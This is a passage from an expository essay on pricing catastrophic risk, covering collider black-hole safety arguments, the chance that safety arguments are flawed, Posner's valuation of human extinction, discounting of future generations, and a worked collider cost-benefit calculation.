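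Public concern had by then moved to black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has hidden extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

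Johnson's claim that CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation goes too far, because Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to decay this way before reaching the walls of the detector. They also set out what would happen if that expectation was wrong. They calculated that cosmic rays have already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun to about a billion. But the loophole about speed applies here too, since the products of natural collisions move much faster than many of those made in a collider.

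Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave the detailed answer in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first argued that a black hole should decay in about 10^-27 seconds, because the particles that can combine to make it should also be able to emerge from it. If the black holes did not decay, most would carry an electric charge from the quarks that made them. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both still exist. The danger therefore requires black holes that lose their charge but do not decay, a combination for which physicists have no consistent theory. Black holes of this kind made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, but a slow one made at the LHC might stay inside the Earth.

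Giddings and Mangano then assumed that a black hole was inside the Earth. How quickly it would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If the distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole could not do serious damage within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that stopped inside white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, and consumed them, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance remains at which the Earth is in danger. Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

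This argument is better than its predecessors because it holds even if Hawking was wrong. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability, which an economist would need to calculate the expected loss. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed their conclusion, and they answered some of his points. Johnson also questions the independence of the assessors. Four of the five people who wrote the official report worked in CERN's Theory Division, and one of them, John Ellis, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Such close ties give outsiders, including the critics who went to court, a reason to ask how likely an undetected mistake is, although they do not make a calculation wrong.

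### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, built that question into the probability. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The disaster can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed. These two cases cover every possibility and cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

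The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar turns the equation into:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that this is 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in a million. The total is slightly more than 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same correction would hardly change a reported risk of 10%.

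To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also separated three places where an argument can fail:

- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them. Allowing for physicists' greater care, Ord and colleagues thought 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations reasonable.
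- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

The CERN strangelet paper takes about 30 steps to derive its limit on the risk. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the paper reports. Ord and colleagues also cite the survivorship problem as a real flaw that went unnoticed until RHIC had been running for five years.

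These error rates are rough guides at best. Retractions in medicine may not be a good measure of errors in particle physics, and many mistakes do not change a paper's conclusion. For example, correcting for the survivorship problem did not show that the collider was dangerous.

P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, is the most important number and the hardest to estimate. No study of retractions or drug charts can provide it. In the example above, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million reduces the total probability of disaster to about 2 in a billion, while raising it to 1 in 10 increases the total to 1 in 10,000. Earlier accelerators offer little evidence, because there have been few of them and nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

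Ord and colleagues tried to show that if society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the LHC, its defenders would have to believe that the second term of the formula was below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without a substantive argument. Many physicists would put it far lower, reasoning that a mistake about white dwarfs does not stop black holes from decaying. That reply is fair, and it fits Ord and colleagues' advice to use several arguments, so that one still supports the conclusion if another fails. But the chances of failure can be multiplied together only if the arguments are independent, and Kent had warned that the theoretical and observational cases against strangelets share assumptions.

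One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that no known mechanism links a pencil to the end of the world, so holding it is as likely to cause catastrophe as dropping it. But physicists can describe such a mechanism for a collider, however improbable. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

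## Putting a price on human extinction

Posner priced the end of the human race at $600 trillion. He doubled the 6 billion people then alive as a rough allowance for future lives, then valued each of the 12 billion lives at $50,000. The reviewer in Mises Daily called the figure an "unintentional reductio ad absurdum", an argument that refutes itself by reaching an absurd conclusion. The price per life is stranger than the total, because it is less than a hundredth of the $7 million that Posner accepted as the usual value of a statistical life.

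Part of the difference comes from income. As Stone notes, the $7 million comes from studies in wealthy countries, and people with less money pay less for safety. That could justify a worldwide average of perhaps $2 million, the figure Posner used for one of the other disasters he considered. The rest comes from what Parson called Posner's "strangest proposal", which was to cut the value of a life a hundredfold when the probability of death is below 1 in a million.

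People pay less to avoid smaller risks. If a life is valued at $5 million, avoiding a 1 in 1 million risk of death is worth $5, and avoiding a 1 in 10 million risk is worth 50 cents. Posner's rule also lowers the value of a life as the risk shrinks, which reduces the second payment to half a cent.

### Three reasons for the cut

Posner pointed out that studies of wages and safety products do not cover risks this small. Parson replied that such studies could hardly cover them, because the sums involved would be a few dollars or less. This lack of evidence is also no reason to prefer a hundredfold cut to no cut.

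Posner also relied on research showing that people tend to ignore very small risks. Parson found the research more ambiguous. People often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, as Posner acknowledged a few paragraphs later, and a strangelet accident would be all three. Fischhoff, who worked in this field, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that his own reading of the psychology literature often did not match Posner's conclusions.

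The remaining reason was an analogy with very large risks. Suppose someone asks $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is about 167 times as dangerous, but hardly anyone would play for 167 times as much, about $1.17 million. Posner suggested that since the price of risk does not rise in proportion to the risk at the high end, it may not fall in proportion at the low end.

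A standard economic model shows why the analogy fails. Let u(W) be the satisfaction that a living person gets from wealth W, and let death count as zero. A payment m exactly compensates for a probability of death p when:

(1 − p) × u(W + m) = u(W)

When the risk p is small, the payment m is approximately p × u(W)/u′(W), where u′(W) is the satisfaction from one more dollar. Dividing m by p then gives a value of life of u(W)/u′(W), however small the risk becomes. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of wealth and the person has $3.5 million. He would ask $1.54 million for a 1 in 6 risk, which implies a value of $9.24 million per life. For a 1 in 1,000 risk he would ask about $7,010, which implies $7.01 million, and for a 1 in a million risk he would ask $7, which implies $7 million. Parson made the same point more generally, arguing that in consistent models the value of life settles at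 a constant, typically once the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. The Russian roulette example therefore gives no reason to expect the value of life to drop suddenly at 1 in a million.

The cut also counts improbability twice, because the expected loss is already the loss multiplied by its probability. If the chance of a disaster falls from 2 in a million to 1 in 2 million, the expected loss should fall to a quarter, but under Posner's rule it falls to one four-hundredth.

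The answer even depends on the period the analyst chooses. A risk of 1 in 5 million a year, the Brookhaven committee's limit in case III, is below the threshold, but over the collider's ten-year run it adds up to 2 in a million, which is above it. The victims would therefore be valued 100 times as highly in the ten-year calculation as in the annual one.

### Why a smaller disaster came out costlier

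The effect is clearest when Posner's three catastrophes are compared. Parson describes Posner's figures for extinction and for the impact of an asteroid 2 kilometres across. The impact had a yearly probability of about 1 in 250,000, so the cut did not apply to it. The magazine Reason reported the third calculation, for a biological attack on the United States, from a talk Posner gave in 2005.

| Disaster | Lives counted | Price per life | Posner's total | Deaths at $2 million each |
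|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, by strangelet or large asteroid | 12 billion | $50,000 | $600 trillion | $24 quadrillion |
| Asteroid 2 kilometres across | 1.5 billion | $2 million | $3 quadrillion | $3 quadrillion |
| Biological attack on the United States | 100 million | $7 million | $1 quadrillion, including $300 trillion for pain and suffering | $200 trillion |

Posner counts eight times as many lives for extinction as for the smaller asteroid, because four times as many people die and he then doubles the number. But he prices each life at a fortieth as much, so his total for extinction is only a fifth as large. That total is also smaller than his figure for the death of 100 million Americans, even though extinction would kill them too, so his figures can't be a sensible way to rank these disasters.

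Parson calculated that without the cut, extinction would cost 40 to 100 times as much, or $24 quadrillion to $60 quadrillion, depending on the adjustment for differences in wealth between countries. American agencies have since raised their values. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023 prices, and the Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure, $7.4 million in 2006 prices, is about $11 million after inflation. At $13.2 million each, Posner's 12 billion lives would cost about $158 quadrillion, more than 250 times his total. That is too high for the whole world, because it assumes everyone would pay as much as an American to reduce the risk of death.

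In Posner's defence, he used the low value only to set a lower bound on the loss from the two least likely disasters. Parson accepted that a more conventional value would strengthen Posner's case for more protection. But a lower bound can only support an argument for precautions, because a project that passes the test when extinction costs $600 trillion might fail at $24 quadrillion.

### Whether anyone can price extinction

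Some critics objected to the whole exercise. Lisa Heinzerling, a Georgetown law professor who had once been Posner's law clerk, according to the author note in Heinzerling and Ackerman's *Pricing the Priceless*, reviewed his book in "The Accidental Environmentalist" (2006). The Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005) summarizes her main argument, that Posner's own doubts undermine his method. He admitted that the probabilities were often unknowable, that some benefits were incalculable and that people disagreed about how much the future matters. Heinzerling found these doubts persuasive and thought they applied equally to radioactive waste, toxic chemicals and ordinary pollution. She thought the book was very fine on catastrophes and the limits of economic methods, but disappointing where it went on using those methods and tried in vain to "patch up the holes".

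The $50,000 life is a good example of such a patch. But Heinzerling's argument is a stronger reason to distrust the result than to avoid the calculation. Fischhoff read Posner as using economics to inform decisions without dictating them, for example by making people ask whether to discount future lives. He also thought an analyst could keep the discipline of the method without pricing everything, and could weigh the loss of biodiversity, for example, without the "tortured exercise" of turning it into money.

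A government that refuses to put a price on lives still implies one through its decisions. According to Stone, Posner found that the values implied by federal regulation ranged from $100,000 per death for unvented space heaters to $92 billion for two herbicides in drinking water. Agencies could save more people for the same money by moving some of it from the herbicides to the heaters. This is a strong argument for using a common price across ordinary risks, but a weaker one for extinction, where there are no past decisions to compare.

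A narrower objection concerns willingness to pay, on which the value of a statistical life depends. In a 1999 article that Stone quotes, Heinzerling objected that studies of a person's willingness to pay measure "only the value she places on an increased risk of death". Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, accepted the point in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), but thought that such a value was often enough for policy. Extinction looks like a suitable case in this respect, since a collider would expose each person to a very small risk.

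The harder problem is that everyone would die at once. A worker who accepts a higher wage for a dangerous job expects his children, friends and country to outlive him, and no wage study measures what he would pay to prevent all of them from dying with him. Multiplying the value of one life by 6 billion therefore gives the cost of 6 billion separate deaths and omits any further loss from everyone dying together. Most people probably care enough about what happens after they die to make the true figure higher, but nobody knows by how much.

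Stone raised the opposite possibility, that if everyone died instantly and without warning, there would arguably be no loss because nobody would be left to bear it. That reasoning would also imply, wrongly, that killing a hermit painlessly in his sleep causes no loss. The value of a statistical life measures what living people would give up beforehand to avoid a risk, and they can want to avoid extinction whether or not anyone would be left to mourn it.

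Disasters with survivors are easier to price because analysts can estimate what recovery would cost. In 2015 Martin Rees told the Guardian that reducing the asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. According to Boslough (2019), this rough figure assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, each valued at several million dollars, and that recovery would cost a decade of world output, or about $1 quadrillion. An analysis of extinction has to leave out the recovery cost, although this doesn't make the disaster less severe. Boslough doubted that anyone could objectively quantify irreplaceable losses, including individual lives, because people value them so differently.

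Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, reviewed Posner's book alongside one by Heinzerling and Ackerman, and defended pricing with qualifications. He thought it worked best where the people a regulation protects also pay for it. In his example, workers value the removal of a 1 in 10,000 risk at $600, so a law that removes it but costs each of them $1,000 in wages leaves them worse off by their own judgement. The case is harder when other people pay, because a regulation may then do more good than harm even if its monetary costs exceed its monetary benefits. Stopping a collider is one of these harder cases, because it would protect everyone on Earth, while much of the loss would fall on physicists and anyone who might have used their discoveries.

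Sunstein also argued that people are citizens, not only consumers. Someone who would pay just a few dollars for a slightly safer car may still believe, after public discussion, that no laboratory should gamble with human survival. The car purchase is a poor guide to that belief. Rosen likewise thought that politics, not experts, should settle such disputes over values. But Sunstein supported cost-benefit analysis because people misjudge danger, and voters are as prone to this as shoppers. His position makes most sense if citizens see the cost-benefit figures before they decide and remain free to reject the policy those figures favor.

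### People who would never exist

Posner described his doubling of the population as a crude adjustment. It gives all later generations together the same weight as the people alive today, and it is not based on any theory or forecast. Kent had estimated that 100 quadrillion people might live before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Posner thought that counting them all equally would require the present generation to live at a minimal level for their sake.

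RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000. Extinction would then cost $150 quintillion, which implies about 3 quadrillion people. The journalist Bryan Walsh concluded that the world could reasonably spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid catastrophe, more than nine times the value of the global economy. That figure assumes a yearly probability of 1 in 200,000. At 1 in 100 million, which is closer to the estimates for an impact that could kill everyone, the limit falls to $1.5 trillion a year, an enormous sum but one the world could pay.

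Whether to count future people in the calculation is an ethical question. Leigh described two positions that the philosopher Derek Parfit had distinguished. On the total view, the total amount of well-being matters, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed. Leigh found it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, and pointed out that many people want to be good ancestors. A defender of the person-affecting view could reply that being a good ancestor means treating any descendants well, but doesn't require having them.

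In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) took the total view and calculated the cost of saving a life-year, meaning one year of one person's life. He considered a hypothetical $20 billion asteroid defence that would work for a century. The chance of an extinction-level impact in that time was about 1 in a million, and he assumed that the system would halve it. He also assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of 10 billion, for a total of 16 quadrillion life-years. Reducing the probability of losing them by 1 in 2 million would save 8 billion life-years on average, at $2.50 each, without discounting those in the distant future. American health programmes often spend more than $100,000 to save a life-year.

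The cost per life-year depends mostly on how long humanity is assumed to survive otherwise. If people would die out in 1,000 years anyway, the cost rises to $4,000 per life-year, which is still cheap. The result changes if only people now alive count. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the loss from everyone dying tomorrow at 247 billion life-years, based on 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live.

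| Whose lives count | Life-years at stake | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 247 billion | About $160,000 |
| 10 billion people at a time for 1,000 years | 10 trillion | $4,000 |
| 10 billion people at a time for 1.6 million years | 16 quadrillion | $2.50 |

If only the 7.6 billion people are counted, Matheny's system would save 3,800 lives on average, at about $5.3 million each. It would be worth building at the American value of $7 million per life, but not at Posner's worldwide value of $2 million. The choice between ethical views changes the cost per life-year by a factor of about 65,000 and can determine whether the project goes ahead.

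Matheny also claimed that ordinary valuations would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity would be extinct within a generation. Extinction-level impacts can account for only a small part of that sum. At 1 in 100 million a year, they would kill an average of 60 people a year out of 6 billion, a loss of $420 million at $7 million per life. Most of the sum presumably comes from smaller, more frequent impacts. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* later built on Matheny's estimate and sorted the objects by diameter, the best single guide to how much damage each could do.

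When the probability of extinction is higher, the decision depends less on how much future people count. If the same $20 billion could halve a 1% risk of extinction this century, it would save 38 million present lives on average, at about $530 each, and people could approve it without accepting the total view. Leigh cited a 2025 analysis of AI by the economist Charles Jones in which, under some assumptions, spending 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The ethical dispute matters most for hazards such as strangelets, where the estimated probability is so small that present lives alone may not justify much spending.

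It also affects which disasters are worst. Parson thought the most important threshold was the destruction of advanced civilisation, and saw less significance in the death of the "remaining hungry bands". That is reasonable if the loss is mainly the people killed and the way of life destroyed. On the total view, the survivors could matter more than everyone who had already died, if their descendants could recover and live good lives for another million years.

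## Discounting harm to later generations

Many catastrophes would fall partly on people who are not yet born, so an analyst who has priced a loss must also decide how much its date matters. Economists convert a future loss into its present value, the sum today that they treat as equivalent:

present value = loss / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. The divisor, (1 + r)^t, compounds like interest, so it becomes enormous over several centuries.

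| Years until the loss | Divisor at 2% | At 3% | At 5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 11 | 29 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19 | 132 | 868 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 2.6 million | 39 billion | 490 trillion |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today counts the same as 39 billion deaths 500 years from now. At 3%, Posner's $600 trillion valuation of human extinction shrinks to about $87 if the extinction is a thousand years away. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (2007), the economist Kip Viscusi wrote that such results "need not be a cause for alarm", because they follow from treating every effect of a policy consistently. Samida and Weisbach, who also defended discounting, conceded that its effect over long periods can astonish even people who know the concept well.

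The choice of discount rate can reverse a decision. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, imagined a town called Presentville, where a polluting activity brings $60 to each of 100,000 residents, or $6 million in total. A century later the pollution will kill 100 people in the same town, by then called Futureville. Valued at $8 million each, the deaths cost $800 million. The present value of that cost is about $42 million at a 3% rate, so the pollution should stop, but only about $922,000 at 7%, so it should continue. (Sunstein and Rowell printed $58,100 for the 7% case, which is the figure for 10%, but their conclusion still holds.) The costs and benefits are equal at a rate of just over 5%.

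### Why a later loss might count for less

Broughel (2017), in *The Social Discount Rate*, lists several reasons why economists discount, including impatience, the return on capital and the falling value of extra consumption as people get richer. Not all of these reasons apply to deaths or to catastrophes.

If someone invests $100 now at 3.5% a year, it will grow to about $200 in twenty years and can pay for that amount of repairs then. Parfit accepted that delay can be costly in this way, but he denied that this justifies a general discount rate, because people consume some benefits as they arrive and cannot invest them. If a new airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, for example, people lose the enjoyment of it in every future year, and they could not have invested one year's enjoyment to get more later.

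Later generations may also be richer, so an extra dollar would benefit them less. The economist Thomas Schelling compared spending on climate change to foreign aid, and saw little reason for poorer people today to help richer people in the future. Sunstein and Rowell replied that the comparison with aid ignores who causes the harm. If people today plant a bomb that will explode in two centuries, its victims can claim compensation.

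Growing wealth is also a reason to give future deaths more weight, because richer people pay more for safety. Suppose the value of a statistical life grows by 2% a year and the analyst discounts at 3%. A death a century away then counts for 38% as much as a death today, compared with 5% if the analyst leaves out the growth. A catastrophe might also leave the survivors poorer than people are now, in which case an extra dollar would help them more than it would help people today.

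One reason to discount a future loss is that humanity may die out before it occurs. If an unrelated disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the human race each year, there is about a 90% chance that people will still be around to suffer a loss a century away. That justifies an annual discount rate of 0.1%, far below the rates that governments use.

Finally, people may simply prefer to have good things sooner and bad things later. Michael Moore and Viscusi found that people discount risks to their own lives at about 2% a year. Sunstein and Rowell pointed out that when people are asked about other people's lives, their answers depend on how the question is asked. In a survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues, people thought saving one life today was as good as saving 45 lives in a hundred years, which implies a rate of 3.9%. But other research found that most people consider one death from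 pollution next year and one in a hundred years "equally bad", which implies a rate of zero.

Economists often combine these reasons in the Ramsey equation, which Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, examines term by term:

r = δ + ηg

The term δ covers impatience and the chance that the world ends, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, g is 2% and η is 1.5, the discount rate r is 3%, so someone who cares equally about every generation can still discount money at 3%. But if a disaster made people 1% poorer every year, the same person would use a rate of −1.5%, and a dollar lost later would count for more than a dollar lost today.

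### Whether to discount deaths

Someone who drinks arsenic in tap water today may develop cancer in twenty years. Revesz (1999), in *Environmental regulation, cost-benefit analysis, and the discounting of human lives*, distinguished this kind of latent harm from harm to later generations. With latent harm, the person exposed is also the one who falls ill, and almost everyone would rather face cancer in twenty years than now. Some discounting therefore reflects the victim's own preference, although Revesz thought the rate should probably be lower than the market rate, because nobody can invest years of health. By this argument, the Environmental Protection Agency was wrong to count a future death from arsenic the same as an immediate one.

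Revesz found no good reason to count the death of a ten-year-old a century from now for less than the death of a ten-year-old today. The two are different people, and the later child will not have enjoyed an extra hundred years of life.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit had argued more broadly in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992) that a genetic deformity in twenty years is no less bad than the same deformity today, and that a person's impatience about his own life is no guide to weighing other people's. If distant forecasts are less reliable, an analyst should lower the probability of the harm rather than discount the harm for its date. Cowen (2007) described a common reply from economists, that the problem largely solves itself because people care about their children and grandchildren and because owners of lasting assets gain by looking after them. These motives may protect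 a forest, but they do little to prevent extinction, because no family or landowner can do much about it alone.

The best-known argument for discounting future lives is that an agency that refused to do so would never save any. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin (1983) considered an agency that discounts its costs but counts every life equally, no matter when it is saved. Suppose $100 million will save 100 people today. If the agency instead invests the money at 5% for a year, it will have $105 million and can save 105 people. The same reasoning will favour another delay every year, so the agency will never spend the money.

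This argument assumes that an agency can still save people later at the same price. Revesz objected that environmental damage may worsen or become irreversible while the agency waits. Trachtenberg, a later critic of discounting, pointed out that health care costs rise faster than other prices, and if the cost of saving a life grows as fast as the agency's investments, the agency gains nothing by waiting. Ackerman and Heinzerling replied that the public would not accept so many deaths in the meantime, but as Sunstein and Rowell noted, this doesn't show that the logic is wrong. Revesz's objection is strongest where extinction is possible, because an asteroid could kill everyone while the agency waits for its asteroid fund to grow.

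Ackerman and Heinzerling also complained that discounting looks like an excuse for "foisting our problems off onto the people who come after us". Sunstein and Rowell thought both sides had missed that agencies discount money, not lives, because they value a risk by what people would pay to avoid it. To show this, they imagined a Last Generation with no successors. If its members would pay $80 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying now, they would pay less now to avoid the same risk in twenty years, and the agency need only find out how much. Alternatively, the agency could estimate what they will pay in twenty years. That might be $100 because they will be richer, but everyone agrees that future money should be discounted.

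The argument works for people weighing their own money against their own risks, but Sunstein and Rowell acknowledged that it does not settle what one generation owes another. Presentville could invest $922,000 at 7% and hand Futureville $800 million a century later, but its residents might spend the money instead. Sunstein and Rowell concluded that agencies should keep discounting and that the present generation should meet its obligations to later ones separately. They warned that refusing to discount could hurt later generations, who usually benefit from the wealth earlier ones build up.

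A compensation fund suits pollution better than extinction. It could improve Futureville's hospitals and save other lives there, but it cannot compensate anyone after everybody has died. The return on investment therefore doesn't justify imposing a risk of extinction, and the case for protecting later generations depends entirely on the separate obligation that Sunstein and Rowell did not work out.

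Eric Posner, a Chicago law professor and Richard Posner's son, argued in "Agencies Should Ignore Distant-Future Generations" (2007) that agencies should leave distant-future generations out of their cost-benefit analyses, and that elected officials should decide what to do for them. This is a sensible limit on unelected regulators, but it works only if politicians take up the question. Richard Posner's point about politicians' short terms gives reason to doubt that they will.

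### Rates that fall over time

Nobody knows what investments will earn a century from now. In the late 1990s Martin Weitzman, who later wrote the paper on extreme climate outcomes, argued that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose the right rate is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The expected present value of a future loss is then the average of its present values at those two rates, rather than its present value at the average rate of 4%.

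| Years until a $1,000 loss | Present value at 1% | At 7% | Average | Single rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $508 | $707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | $370 | $1.15 | $185 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $6.91 | Almost nothing | $3.45 | 1.1% |

After a century, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case, because the 7% case is worth only about a dollar. The average of $185 is more than nine times the $20 that discounting at 4% would give. Over longer periods, the effective rate falls towards 1%. At the effective rate for 100 years, the deaths in Futureville have a present value of $148 million, so the pollution should stop.

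The argument requires lasting uncertainty about the discount rate. If the rate jumped at random between 1% and 7% every year, high and low years would tend to balance out, and the effective rate would stay at about 3.9% no matter how distant the loss was.

Sarinsky (2016), in *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon*, called falling discount rates "a promising alternative" for climate policy. Viscusi preferred a single riskless rate and objected that special low rates for later generations create inconsistencies. A government might decide today that a sacrifice in a hundred years will be worthwhile, then refuse to make it when the time comes because the higher short-term rate applies. That reversal would be reasonable if officials had learned in the meantime that the true rate was 7%, but not if they had learned nothing and were only following a fixed schedule of rates.

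### The rates that Posner and the government used

Richard Posner regarded trade-offs between present and future as the deepest conceptual problem in climate policy but, according to Parson, avoided it in his own analysis. He sketched a few alternatives to conventional discounting, but barely developed them and never used them. He did see a weakness in relying on investment to compensate later victims of global warming, since he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would create and maintain a fund for them. That left prevention as the only realistic way to help them.

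In his calculations, Posner used a constant discount rate of 3%. He assumed that abrupt climate change would permanently reduce national income by a fifth, and he put the present value of the United States' loss at $67 trillion. The present value of a constant, perpetual yearly loss is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so his figure corresponds to $2 trillion a year divided by 0.03. Counting the first 33 years in full and ignoring all later ones gives the same result. The total would have been $29 trillion at 7% and $200 trillion at 1%.

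Posner's sum also starts the loss immediately, while Parson thought it should start a few decades later. A thirty-year delay would reduce the $67 trillion to about $28 trillion.

Posner's 3% was one of the two official discount rates. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Circular A-4, its main guide to regulatory analysis, in 2003 and asked agencies to show their results at both 3% and 7%. It had suggested 10% in the 1980s. OMB's guidelines did not bind agencies, and practice had long been erratic. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency used 10% for locomotive emissions, 7% for drinking water and 3% for lead-based paint. Viscusi considered the 2003 rates more reasonable than the earlier ones but criticised OMB for also allowing open-ended lower rates for effects on later generations.

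OMB issued a revised Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023). The new default discount rate was 2%. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), part of the companion guide to federal spending programmes, derives the same rate by taking the long-run return on ten-year government bonds after inflation, 1.7%, and adding 0.3 percentage points to allow for a different measure of inflation. OMB (2023) planned to update the rate for regulations every three years.

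In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision and reinstated the 2003 version, as described in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental data group EDGI. American regulators therefore use discount rates of 3% and 7% again. A memorandum from OMB (2026) sets other rates for purposes such as leasing, but excludes regulatory analysis. A loss a century away now counts for about 2.7 times less at 3%, and about 120 times less at 7%, than it did at the revision's 2% rate.

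### Dangers a few years away

The choice of discount rate matters much less when the danger is close. A loss five years away is divided by 1.10 at 2%, 1.16 at 3% and 1.40 at 7%. If a machine carries the same small risk in each of ten years, the discounted total is about 8.5 times the yearly expected loss at 3% and about 7 times at 7%. That difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the probability, since two of the Brookhaven committee's limits differed by a factor of 500,000. Most of the victims would also be people alive now, so the argument about comparing generations hardly applies to their deaths.

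Private developers may discount at higher rates. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025) argue in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* that corporations typically discount the future more steeply than society should, and so cause too much future harm. Even a company that discounted at 15% would still count about half of a loss five years away, but it would count less than a thousandth of a loss fifty years away.

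The discount rate still matters a great deal for people who would never be born because of an early extinction. Discounted at 3%, Matheny's 16 quadrillion future life-years shrink to about 333 billion, a reduction by a factor of 48,000. The same rate reduces the value of the lives of people who would die in an extinction five years away by only about 14%.

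## Combining the numbers: the collider calculation and inverse cost-benefit analysis

Posner brought the probability, the price of extinction and the discount rate together in a calculation about RHIC. According to Stone, he started from a collider that cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and he expected it to run for ten years. He put its benefits at $250 million a year. At a 3% discount rate, ten yearly payments are worth about 8.53 times one payment, which gives these totals:

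| | Per year | Over ten years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $250 million | $2.1 billion |
| Running costs | $130 million | $1.1 billion |
| Construction | | $600 million |
| Net value before risk | | $400 million |
| Expected loss from extinction | $60 million | $500 million |
| Net value after risk | | −$100 million |

The expected loss comes from a 1 in 10 million chance each year of losing $600 trillion, the value Posner assigns to the human race. Including this risk turns the collider from a good investment into a bad one, but by a narrow margin. Without Posner's rounding, the risk lowers the net value from $424 million to −$88 million.

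### Changing one number at a time

Parson varied Posner's inputs to see whether the conclusion would hold. The table below includes his main variations and several others, all calculated without intermediate rounding.

| Change to Posner's figures | Net value |
|---|---|
| None | −$88 million |
| Yearly risk of 1 in 500 million, the main CERN limit | $413 million |
| Yearly risk of 1 in 5 million, Brookhaven's case III | −$600 million |
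| Benefits of $200 million a year and no risk at all | −$3 million |
| Benefits of $1 billion a year | $6.3 billion |
| Extinction priced at $24 quadrillion | −$20 billion |
| Extinction at $24 quadrillion and a risk of 1 in 500 million | $14 million |
| Discount rate of 7% | −$179 million |
| Fifteen years of operation | $116 million |

The CERN limit reduces the cost of the risk from about $500 million to about $10 million, and Brookhaven's lowest limit, 1 in 500 billion a year, reduces it to about $10,000. Parson wrote that under the CERN limit the collider would be worth building if its benefits were at least $190 million a year. The correct figure is about $202 million, since the collider needs $200 million a year in benefits to cover its own costs.

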